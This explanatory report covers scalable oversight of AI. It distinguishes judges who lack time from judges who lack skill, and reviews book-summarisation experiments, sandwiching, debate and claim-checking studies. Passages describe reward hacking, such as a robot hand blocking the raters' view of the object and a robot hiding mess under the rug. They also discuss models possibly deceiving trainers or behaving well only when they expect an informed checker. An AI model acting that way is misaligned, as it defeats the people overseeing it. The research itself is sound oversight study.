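# Effort gaps and competence gaps in tests of human oversight of AI

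## Two reasons a person may fail to check an AI's work

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision of AI systems accurate on tasks people cannot easily evaluate unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues set out the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It has become more pressing because language models now produce long documents, software and research, and people may have no quick way to tell whether the output is any good.

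The problem arises because developers train models on people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first ask people to look at outputs, often in pairs, and mark the one they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. No step compares an output with the truth. If people reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly and the final step makes it more common.

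In a robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, raters watched flat renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on a flat screen. This is reward hacking, in which a model in training earns rising reward without doing the task better, by exploiting the errors of the judge (the person or weaker model that decides whether an AI's answer is right). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to notice. A judge's record on ordinary work may therefore overstate how well the judge will do on work that a model has learned to make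 pleasing.

### Too little time or too little skill

Judges go wrong for all sorts of reasons, boredom included. Two of them call for different remedies.

In an **effort gap**, the checker could judge the work correctly but lacks the time. In a **competence gap**, the checker could not judge the work correctly even with ample time and full access to the material. Both terms are coined here. The literature has no settled term for an effort gap. Papers often call a competence gap "capability asymmetry", but they sometimes use that phrase for any advantage the AI has over its judge.

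The distinction appears repeatedly in other words. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an effort gap. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office, and the ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail". The user can judge the work well, but nobody has a few hours for every training example. Developers therefore rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from visible dirt has an incentive to hide the mess under the rug. The remedies that Amodei and colleagues discuss are mostly ways to need less of the user's time. For instance, the robot could see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and learn from more easily obtained signals in between.

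Six years later the emphasis had moved to skill. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the two definitions and argue that the older problem will come first, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

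Some papers name both causes. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), wrote that tasks are hard to supervise either because they take a lot of time or because they require specialised knowledge. Their example, summarising an entire scientific sub-field, requires both. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that better use of RLHF could address them, and class failures that persist "even given perfect information and extended time" as fundamental, meaning that they would need some other method. An earlier guide, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), says that oversight stops being a question of human effort once artificial general intelligence arrives, because people may no longer be able to tell whether the system is deceiving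 them.

However, writers do not all separate the two reasons in the same way. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to two challenges, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent complexity of what people have to evaluate. It lists book summaries as an example of complexity, but they seem to fit better under cost, since most adults can follow most novels if they read them. A test for telling the two challenges apart would help to classify such cases.

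### Accuracy as a function of time

The following formalisation is original to this report. Let A(t) be a particular judge's accuracy after t hours with full access to the material, where accuracy means agreement with the ground truth, the correct answer known to the experimenters. Let E be an expert's accuracy. In an effort gap, A(t) would reach E with enough time, and the judge falls short only because they have to stop early. In a competence gap, A(t) levels off below E.

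Write b for the number of hours the judge can actually spend, and A(∞) for the level at which the curve flattens. The judge's total shortfall then splits in two:

E − A(b) = [E − A(∞)] + [A(∞) − A(b)]

The first bracket is the competence part and the second is the effort part. Extra hours shrink only the effort part. Most real tasks will have some of each, so the question is how large each part is.

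A judge checking whether a summary of a 100,000-word novel is faithful would need about 6 hours 40 minutes to read the novel at 250 words a minute. (Bowman and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 minutes for a 5,000-word story, which would put the novel at 5 to 10 hours.) After ten minutes of skimming, the judge is close to guessing, but after a day, an attentive reader can catch an invented death or a missing marriage about as well as anyone. The only obstacle is time, and checking 10,000 summaries, each of a different novel, would take one full-time reader about 32 years.

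Suppose a layman must judge whether a thirty-page research proof is valid, and the proof has an error on page nineteen, where the author moves a limit inside an integral without establishing the condition that permits the move. The layman can read every word in an afternoon, but to them the faulty sentence looks exactly like the sentences around it. Rereading the proof, even ten times, does not help much, and after a year the layman may still not have found the error.

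A(t) is meaningful only if the judge's training stays roughly fixed as t increases. Given a year, the layman could study mathematics, but he would then be, in effect, a different judge. Holding training fixed therefore becomes artificial at long durations. An hour with a textbook seems like part of checking and a degree doesn't, but there is no sharp line between them, and the boundary between effort gaps and competence gaps is fuzzy to the same extent. Someone who thinks people can learn almost anything given time will count fewer competence gaps than someone who doesn't.

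Figures from Bowman and colleagues roughly illustrate how the test works on real tasks. They asked hired participants, working without a model's help, to answer four-option questions from two collections. One collection, QuALITY, asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and the participants had five minutes for each question. They got 48.6% right, against a published figure of 93.5% for people with no time limit. The two figures come from different people, so they don't show how much the same participants would improve with more time. But QuALITY's questions were written for educated adults who have read the story properly, so nearly all of the 45-point shortfall looks like an effort gap.

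The second collection, MMLU, draws on school, university and professional exams. Participants scored 57.2% without a time limit, against an estimated 90% for experts. This looks more like a competence gap, since people who don't know pharmacology won't learn it by spending longer on a question about it. The case isn't clear-cut, though, because participants could not consult the web or any other outside source. Some of them would surely have scored closer to the experts with a library and a free week.

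Readers can also mistake the time raters were allowed for the time they spent. Casper and colleagues support their "fundamental" category with a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people checking model-written summaries of passages missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. A(t) may have plateaued, but the raters may equally have stopped early. Casper and colleagues point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per example and so have an incentive to cut corners. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to record how long each rater spent and see whether the slower raters did better.

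*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, each with an Elo score like those used in chess. It plots oversight skill against general capability, whereas A(t) is plotted against time. Oversight skill is flat at low capability, where the overseer is incompetent at the task, then rises linearly until further capability adds nothing. The model has no term for how long the overseer spends checking, so it cannot distinguish a capable judge in a hurry from an incapable one with plenty of time.

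### Gaps relative to some people and to everyone

Whether a gap exists depends on both the judge and the task. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, one participant scored 89% on QuALITY within the five-minute limit, while the others averaged 49%. Another scored 84% on MMLU. The researchers suspected that the first was unusually good at speed-reading and the second at trivia. They left both out of the results because people without a gap cannot be used to test whether a model's help closes one.

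The layman's trouble with the proof is a competence gap relative to some people, because a specialist could find the error. Bowkis and colleagues describe such tasks as easy for a domain expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert. They also worry about a worse case, in which the safety of very advanced systems rests on arguments no human can follow, built on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns a model has picked up across vast amounts of data. That would be a competence gap relative to everyone. A paper on political authority, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), similarly distinguishes "bounded" from "radical" asymmetry. The asymmetry becomes radical once the overseeing body can no longer evaluate the AI independently enough for checks such as accountability to work. The paper treats the shift from bounded to radical as gradual.

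When the gap is relative to everyone, E drops out of the formula because no expert can supply it. Only the best human judge's curve remains, and it levels off below the accuracy the job requires. Usually nobody can mark the answers, so researchers cannot measure how far below. They therefore nearly always study gaps relative to some people and hope that the findings extend to gaps relative to everyone.

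An effort gap can also apply to everyone collectively. If AI systems write more code than all competent reviewers together have time to read, most lines will go unchecked, even though a reviewer could check any one of them.

### Withholding the text from the judge

Many experiments create neither gap directly. In a hidden-text experiment, the researchers give a document to the AI systems but not to the judge, which papers call "information asymmetry". Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran several such tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judge saw only the passages that the AIs chose to quote and had a tool to verify that the quotations were genuine. The researchers distinguished these tasks from ones where the judge and the AIs had the same information but differed in skill or reasoning.

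This is a third situation because A(t) assumes full access, which the judge doesn't have. Without the document, the judge gets no better with more time, which resembles a competence gap. With the document, the judge becomes more accurate while reading, as with an effort gap. Researchers can therefore use the set-up to simulate either gap. It is cheap to run, and it makes the judge depend on the AI for evidence, as someone short of time or skill would. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that many studies chose QuALITY because it suits this kind of simulation, even though the underlying reading task is not particularly complex. The judge can normally understand any quotation provided, whereas the layman has page nineteen open and can't understand it.

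### Debate, consultancy, critique and sandwiching

Four terms recur in the experiments on all of this.

In debate, two AI systems argue, usually for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge weaker than both debaters could still pick the right side.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may ask questions before deciding. They commonly have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues describe as simulating a worst case of RLHF, where the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

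With critique, a model points out possible flaws in a piece of work and the judge takes them into account. People may also train the critic on their own ratings of its criticisms, so the critic's usefulness depends on whether they can recognise a good objection when the critic raises one.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test such methods. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without help from experts, and researchers then use experts or known answers to measure how well they did. The name comes from the model's position between the non-experts and the experts. The design works for either kind of gap. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the people answering MMLU questions lacked knowledge, while those answering QuALITY questions lacked only the fifteen minutes or so needed to read a short story.

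## The case for long documents as an early test of oversight

The case for long documents starts from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She argued that people will probably need to supervise models more capable than almost everyone at almost everything, and that researchers should start practicing on models that already exceed particular people in particular ways, which she called narrowly superhuman models. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training data included so much writing about symptoms and remedies that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so by default it imitated those strangers. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could train it to give the best advice it can, and how they could tell whether it was doing so.

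Cotra restricted the proposal to tasks without an automatic measure of success. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge its moves to train it. No such rules exist for judging health advice or summaries. She also wanted methods that would scale, meaning that researchers should be able to show, or at least argue, that the human effort would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.

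Cotra expected some mundane benefits, such as learning which people make good judges, how to train them and how to phrase the questions. She also thought that if models are going to start deceiving their trainers, it would be better for researchers to encounter the problem while the models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The methods might also carry over to more capable models. If a method let non-experts match experts in several subjects, and none of the experts' knowledge had leaked into the tools, Cotra saw no particular reason why it would stop working just as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Critics doubt that this kind of practice transfers as smoothly as that, and Cotra was very uncertain how much it would help with models that behave well only because they know they are in training.

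Her own examples of sandwiching used competence gaps, in which the judges lacked a skill that some other people have. Non-programmers would supervise a coding model, and people with almost no French would supervise a translator. Long documents offered an easier way to put the judge at a disadvantage. A commenter on her proposal suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time. A follow-up sketched a hidden-text experiment in which a model answers questions about a whole document while each judge sees only about 200 tokens of it, or roughly 150 English words. The follow-up graded this project five out of five for its trustworthy measure of success, because people could read the full document and check the answer. It gave only three out of five for the model's superiority over its judges, because that superiority came partly from artificially restricting what the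 judges could see.

### Summarising a novel in stages

Cotra had wanted to see someone combine human feedback with task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published such an attempt later that year, using entire novels. They name both time and "specialized knowledge" as obstacles in the paper's opening, but with novels the obstacle is mostly time. In OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the team wrote that they wanted people's ability to evaluate models to grow along with the models' capabilities. They planned to give evaluators help from other models.

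The summariser was a version of GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words. The books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into passages of roughly 600 tokens and tried to cut at chapter breaks and other natural boundaries. An average book produced about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarised the result. These two steps repeated until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remained. The summarising tasks form a tree, with the original passages at the bottom and the summary of the whole book at the top.

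A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the model also received the "previous context", Wu and colleagues' term for earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit. When it summarised pages 5 and 6, for instance, it had the text of those pages and the most recent of its summaries of pages 1 to 4.

By the paper's averages, the model condenses the 200 passage summaries into about 20 second-level summaries, those into about three third-level summaries, and those into the summary of the book. Someone judging the last step therefore has fewer than 900 words of source material to read instead of a novel.

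Hired raters supplied the training signal one task at a time. They first wrote summaries for the model to learn to imitate. They then compared summaries the model had written from the same input, and the team used these comparisons to train it further with RLHF. The raters looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of what was important. Higher up the tree, they also looked for larger themes instead of lists of events. They had to allow for length, so that a longer summary would not win just by including more.

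Raters judged each summary only against its direct input. At the bottom of the tree, that input was a passage from the novel, which a rater could read in about two and a half minutes. At every higher level, it was a set of model-written summaries, which the rater treated as accurate. Wu and colleagues considered having raters judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original text when something seemed contradictory or confusing. They found the idea appealing but left it for later because their models could not take in enough text and because it would have complicated the software and the raters' work.

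The tree of tasks saved a lot of human time. Raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task took. The team collected about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, and estimated that in the same hours raters could have read and summarised at most 2,000 different books from start to finish.

However, the factor of 50 assumes that each reading produces only one label. A rater who has finished a book could compare fifty pairs of summaries of it. The reading would then add about a quarter of an hour to each comparison, roughly as long as a whole task from the tree takes. The comparisons would be less varied, since all fifty would concern the same book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that spreading out the reading time could save a lot, but they found it difficult to get several distinct summaries of one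 book from the same person.

The project also produced the mundane know-how that Cotra had hoped for. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. For passages at the bottom of the tree, once the team had somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations, collecting more comparisons improved the model much more efficiently than collecting more demonstrations. The team concluded that they should have started with shorter passages.

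### Scores from people who had read the books

To find out whether the shortcut worked, Wu and colleagues paid people to read a small sample of books in full. They chose the 40 most popular books published in 2020 according to Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Two raters read each book, and each wrote a summary of it. They then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

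Recent books were necessary because GPT-3 had already learned about famous ones in training, so a test on older books would partly have measured its memory. When the team renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the models did significantly worse than people. Raters complained most that the summaries muddled characters, assigning actions and relationships to the wrong people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

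The team trained some models only on the "first subtree", which is the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book (about a twentieth of an average book) and the one summary that combines them. They trained other models on tasks from every level of the tree. The full-tree models did no better on whole books, and the last large one was noticeably worse than the version before it. This result bears on whether the supervision itself scaled.

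One encouraging reading is that people may not need to supervise everything, because a model given feedback on the opening of each book can apply what it learned to the rest. But the tasks near the top of the tree most resemble supervising work that people cannot check directly, and human judgement on those tasks added no benefit that the team could measure.

They offer several possible explanations, including too little tuning and a poor choice of which tasks to sample, and they could not rule out a bug. They also note that the input summaries get worse towards the top, and that raters agreed less with one another when the inputs were less coherent. If that was the main cause, the problem is with the method, because human feedback becomes less reliable at the levels where people most need help.

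### Paying for the truth once

Defenders of long-document tests can count these disappointments in their favour, because the experiment was able to reveal them. Raters who worked on one task at a time saw a series of reasonable summaries, but raters who had read the whole book scored its summary significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Without raters who had read the books, the experiment would have produced only the higher scores.

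The general argument can use the notation from the previous section, where A(t) is a judge's accuracy after t hours with full access and E is an expert's accuracy. Write A_M(b) for the accuracy of a judge who spends b hours using some oversight method M. Researchers want to know two things:

- how much the method helps, A_M(b) − A(b)
- how far it still falls short, E − A_M(b)

When the gap is one of effort, researchers can test an oversight method by giving one group of judges a few minutes without help, giving another group a few minutes with the method, and paying a third group to read the whole document. Because A(t) reaches E with enough time, the third group's answers provide the ground truth, so researchers can tell when the method fails.

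When the competence gap is relative to everyone, researchers cannot get E however much they spend. They can still see that judges using the method approve of more work or feel more confident, but a method that makes people confidently wrong could produce the same observations.

The expense is tolerable because it is paid for the test, not for each training label. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues that put the cost of annotating one book at $200 to $250 and the labour at ten hours, not counting the time to read the book. At that price, annotating 40 books would cost $8,000 to $10,000, while annotating a different book for each of 100,000 training labels would cost at least $20 million. Even the smaller sum can discourage people, and the 2025 paper reports human annotations for summaries of only one book.

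Sandwiching with real experts also supplies a ground truth, but novels have two advantages over medicine. Novel readers are easier to hire than doctors, and the same kind of person can serve on both sides of the comparison. If hurried and unhurried raters come from one pool and see the same summaries, a difference in their verdicts is probably due to how much time they had. When nurses disagree with cardiologists, the cause could be knowledge, professional habit or an honest dispute within medicine.

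This advantage is much smaller for documents that are both long and technical. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) calls it impractical for human judges to read entire long documents from an unfamiliar domain. Its evaluation instead used 20 papers on natural language processing and five PhD students who had each published in that field.

A long-document test could also eliminate bad methods, even if it could never certify good ones, because a method that fails when the judge lacks only time will probably fail when the judge lacks skill too. I think this is mostly right, but a method can also fail on novels because of how novels are written. In a mystery, for example, a detail on page 10 may turn out to matter on page 300.

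Readers' judgments are also an imperfect standard of truth. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better, compared with 50% by chance. A summary's quality is partly a matter of taste, so questions with definite answers make a cleaner test.

Forty books are also too few to expose rare failures. A method that fails on 7% of books would still give a sound verdict on all 40 about once in twenty attempts, so a perfect record would not rule out a failure rate of several per cent. Getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% would take about 300 books without a failure, or 3,600 hours of reading at 12 hours a book. Establishing ground truth is therefore practical for measuring average quality, but it takes much more reading when the failures that matter are rare.

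### Mistakes that pass every check

Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model, given only that passage, summarised the request as one for "her hand in marriage".

A rater who sees only that passage has little reason to object. The rater one level up sees a marriage proposal in the input and, under the rules, should prefer a summary that keeps such an important event. The false proposal can therefore reach the top-level summary even if every rater does the job properly.

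Wu and colleagues report that errors compound as summaries move up the tree. As a hypothetical example, suppose a statement has a 95% chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising without distortion, and later rounds never repair earlier mistakes. About 81% of the statements in the final summary (0.95⁴) would then be accurate. Each rater sees only one round, in which the summary is 95% faithful to its input, so no rater can see the cumulative drop to 81%.

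Letting raters consult the original would help mainly where something looks odd, and an invented marriage proposal would not look odd in a summary of a Jane Austen novel.

The tree does make some errors easier to find. A person who doubts an isolated fact in the final summary can trace it to its source passage and read a page or two instead of the whole book. This works less well for the dance, because the passage itself is ambiguous, and it does not work for omissions, because the summary contains nothing to trace. Wu and colleagues worry in particular about themes that build up from small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to enter a chapter summary, so people checking the higher-level summaries may never see the theme. They leave open which tasks people can split into parts without losing this kind of information.

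In a small side experiment, the researchers took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the final summary contained the answer. The summaries fully answered only 10. When the researchers gave the model the question at every step, so that it could keep whatever was relevant, the number rose to 29. Both figures are probably too low, since many of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong text. Still, the difference suggests that a checker should decide what to check before asking for summaries, because a general-purpose summary often drops the relevant detail.

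### Splitting the text for the checker

The 2021 model results are now out of date. Wu and colleagues split the books because GPT-3 could not take in a novel and raters did not have time to read one. The first reason largely no longer applies, since leading models can now take in a whole novel at once. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in summaries of novels, tests models on stretches of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The longest are nearly fifty times GPT-3's limit and not far short of an average book in the 2021 training set. Some systems still split books that exceed the model's limit. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes doing so, and one of its two procedures merges summaries of chunks much as Wu and colleagues did.

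Raters' limits are still a reason to break tasks into smaller ones. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which considers how people could verify AI-written statements of what large groups think, describes decomposition only in terms of the overseer's limits, not the model's. The splitting continues until it reaches a task "that a human could reliably oversee".

A long-document test measures something different when the model can read the whole book. In 2021 the model and the rater worked from roughly the same short input at any one point in the tree, so the model had no real advantage apart from what it remembered from its training data. A model that has read all of *Pride and Prejudice* can correctly report a request for a dance, but a rater who relies on summaries of separate passages, one of which mentions marriage, may mark the report as wrong. Training on enough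 such ratings would teach the model to repeat the rater's mistake.

When GPT-3 worked its way up the tree of summaries, the tree recorded how each claim reached the top. The checker also loses that record if a model writes the summary in one pass. Someone then has to build the tree afterwards, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at its claims. Checking one passage at a time may not be enough either, since finding the errors in *LongNovel* requires comparing distant chapters. An updated version of the 2021 experiment would give the model the whole novel and the judge a few minutes with whatever aids the method provides, and researchers would still need to pay someone to read the book.

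## The objection that the checker could always have read the book

Critics think novels make an unrepresentative test because someone can always read the book. If a rater could have settled the question alone in a day, the test shows only how to save the rater that day. The critics worry most about systems whose output a rater could not judge even with the extra time.

Different people have made different parts of this argument, often about neighbouring kinds of experiment. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

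1. The rater understands every sentence of the novel and lacks only the time to read it.
2. When someone points to an error in the summary, the rater recognises it.
3. The model is not trying to hide its errors.
4. None of this need hold for a system whose reasoning no person can follow.
5. So a method's success on novels is weak evidence that it will work on such a system.

### Who argues what

Kenton and colleagues object that the judge in hidden-text experiments already has the skill to do the task. They write that earlier debate studies limited the judge "artificially" by showing only short verified quotations. They expect superhuman systems to surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they want the gap between judge and debaters to come from differences in these areas. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for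 Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also say that earlier experimenters used a gap in information to simulate a gap in capability.

The complaint also applies to both papers, though neither is about summaries of novels, because the experimenter creates the handicap and can remove it. Raters of book summaries, by contrast, are free to open the book. It is surprisingly hard to design a test without a removable handicap. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues added a new kind of gap by giving a calculator to the debating models but not to the judge, and an experimenter could close that gap by giving the judge one too.

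Critics point to cases where people can't recognise errors. A commenter under Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was a model whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't. The commenter cited a story from johnswentworth's AI Alignment Forum post *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. In it, a user asks a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and he would have learned this from the model if he had asked. The commenter concluded that people may not understand what they want well enough to ask the right questions, let alone evaluate a design.

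The story doesn't quite show a competence gap, though, because the user would see the problem at once if someone told him about the bomb. The model hides nothing from him, but he doesn't know to ask. Another comment in the discussion gives a closer example, in which a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The commenter expected that an owner with legal training would usually get a much better contract, and saw no good solution to the problem even though people have faced it for centuries. Even if the contract is only three pages long and the owner reads it ten times, the owner may still be unable to judge it.

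Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, questioned the assumption of an innocent model when he commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He saw a possible test in Cotra's idea, in which researchers would build a system that does not fool easily fooled people, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. The test would work only if the system was not capable enough to fool the second group too, researchers did not try too many times, and the system did not anticipate that better-informed people would check its answers. The 2021 summariser presumably did not take into account that some raters had read the whole book. A more capable system might infer this and summarise carefully only when it expects such a reader.

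Yudkowsky raised similar doubts about Cotra's hope that methods would keep working as models surpassed the best humans. A method might have succeeded only because the model could not yet represent human psychology in detail, or because researchers had optimised it only lightly. It might also fail once a system became capable enough to change its environment. He wanted researchers to list such conditions beside their results. He did not call the experiments useless, and he agreed with a description of his view as cautious optimism relative to most other alignment work.

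Hubinger also had doubts, because he expected most of the effort of making a model useful for a particular task to go into engineering that teaches researchers little about alignment. The book project partly supports this, since its findings on the best passage length and the right allowance for long summaries are about summarising books. Cotra replied that a broader goal, such as making GPT-3 honest, would lead people to correct errors they could easily notice anyway, which partly persuaded Hubinger.

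### A judge cannot certify a difference they cannot perceive

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal version of the worry about reasoning nobody can follow. Take everything a judge might have to assess and sort it into groups whose members the judge cannot tell apart. Mahran calls this sorting the judge's partition. Write P(s) for what the judge perceives on seeing a piece of work s. The judge works out any verdict V from that perception, so V(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. It follows that

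if P(s) = P(s′), then V(s) = V(s′).

Two pieces of work that look the same to the judge get the same verdict, whatever the rule.

In Mahran's worked example, a solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A longer rubric does not help if it still covers only the final answer. If all twenty solutions are equally common, this judge will be right half the time about whether the reasoning is valid. If 80% of the solutions with each answer are valid, the judge can score 80% by approving everything, but will catch no flaws.

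The layman with the thirty-page proof is in a similar position, even though he does read the reasoning.

However, this result applies to effort gaps too, since a hurried rater also gives the same verdict to a faithful summary and a false one. With enough extra time, a judge with an effort gap can tell sound work from unsound as well as an expert can, but a judge with a competence gap stops improving while still unable to tell some unsound work from sound work.

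Most of Mahran's theorems concern what a test can show about the model taking it, not whether a summary is faithful. A model that draws every distinction its judge draws can answer exactly as a less discerning model would, so passing the test sets a lower bound on what the model can tell apart but no upper bound. But Mahran also remarks that a pass from a judge whose distinctions are too coarse for the task looks exactly like a pass from an adequate judge, and this applies to checking summaries and proofs too.

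The result also leaves room for oversight methods to work, because it only limits the verdicts a judge can give on two proofs seen separately. It doesn't cover a proof with a critic's comment attached, and the judge may be able to tell a good comment from a bad one.

For instance, a critic could show the layman why moving a limit inside an integral can go wrong. The critic could draw a rectangle on a line, with its left edge at zero, width 1/n and height n. Its area is always 1. But as n grows, the rectangle gets thinner and taller, and every point to the right of zero eventually lies outside it, so the shape it seems to approach has area 0. A layman can follow that with a pencil. He would still have to find out whether the functions in the actual proof behave like the rectangles, which may be beyond him. Mahran notes that debate is aimed at verdicts that depend on distinctions the judge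 cannot draw unaided, and that the theory does not model this limitation.

Mahran also treats perception as all or nothing, and lists this as a limitation. A layman who is right about page nineteen 55% of the time has a little information. The majority verdict of 101 such laymen would be right about 84% of the time if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because a sentence that misleads one layman is likely to mislead others.

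### Checking by people who had already read the book

If checking claims about a novel takes only time, people who have already read the book should be nearly perfect checkers. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) helps to test this. The researchers hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, and had them check five models' summaries of 26 books, nearly all novels. GPT-4 first split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who could search the full text, then labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They took roughly five and a half minutes per claim, including finding quotations and writing explanations.

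The readers marked 247 claims as unfaithful, and Kim and colleagues classified the 205 clearest cases by the reasoning needed to reject them:

| What the reader needed | Share of unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| Indirect reasoning from the book | 50.2% |
| A direct statement in the book | 36.8% |
| A subjective judgement | 7.2% |
| Information from outside the book | 5.7% |

In one direct case, a summary said a character had a "brief affair" with a man who is her husband in the book. The indirect cases took more thought, but ordinary readers worked them out. This appears to support the critics' view that a rater who has had time to read a novel can check claims about it.

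But the table contains only errors that the readers caught. If a reader missed an error, the claim was recorded as faithful. Kim and colleagues hired a second reader for two of the books, which gives a clue to how often that happened. The two readers gave different labels to 10 of 115 claims. If every claim has one right label, at least one reader was wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 10 in 230, or about 4%, and higher if they shared any errors. Four per cent is small compared with what hurried readers miss, but it is not negligible, because the readers marked only about 8% of all claims as unfaithful.

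Carelessness may not be the main reason readers disagree. For five of the books, Kim and colleagues looked for claims that appeared with the same meaning in both the first and last summaries a reader checked. They found 46, and readers labeled all of them the same way both times. Readers therefore seem more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that they interpret the books differently. This evidence is tentative, since many of the 46 claims may have been easy to label.

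Some of the rejected claims look like matters of interpretation. A summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* said that meeting a rival author left the narrator feeling admiration, intimidation and self-doubt. The reader replied that no part of the book shows any admiration. But the narrator is envious and gives an unreliable account of herself, so another careful reader might find some admiration mixed with the envy.

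Irony causes similar trouble. *Pride and Prejudice* opens by declaring it a universal truth that a rich bachelor must want a wife. A reader can know every word of that sentence and still think Austen means it. Rereading may not help, so this reader has a small competence gap. Understanding every sentence is not enough to judge every claim about the book, so the premise that raters lack only time is too strong for themes, irony and implied motives, though it holds much better for plot facts such as deaths and marriages.

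### Quotations and missing questions

Pointing to an error can also be difficult. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about "the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Another thought the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. Kim and colleagues found that the quoted evidence often gave too little context for someone who had not read the book to judge the claim. So a rater who knows the book will usually recognise an error when someone points to it, but a hurried rater who sees only the relevant passage may not.

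Omissions are a problem even for a rater with a patient helper. Readers complained of missing information in 52% to 85% of the summaries, depending on the model. Someone who has not read the book has no reason to ask about a character the summary leaves out, much as the user in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* has no reason to ask about bombs. A long-document test can therefore reproduce the problem of not knowing what to ask, even though a reader with enough time could have checked everything.

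A judge with the whole book can still lack the skill to check claims about it. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, the full text of seven books and had it check one claim at a time. It scored 0.58 at identifying unfaithful claims, on a scale where 1 means catching every one without false alarms. About 75% of the unfaithful claims that Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo wrongly accepted required combining evidence from across the book to refute, compared with 63% of all unfaithful claims for those books. Models have improved a great deal since, so the score is little guide to what they can do now, but it shows that checking a novel took some skill as well as access to the text.

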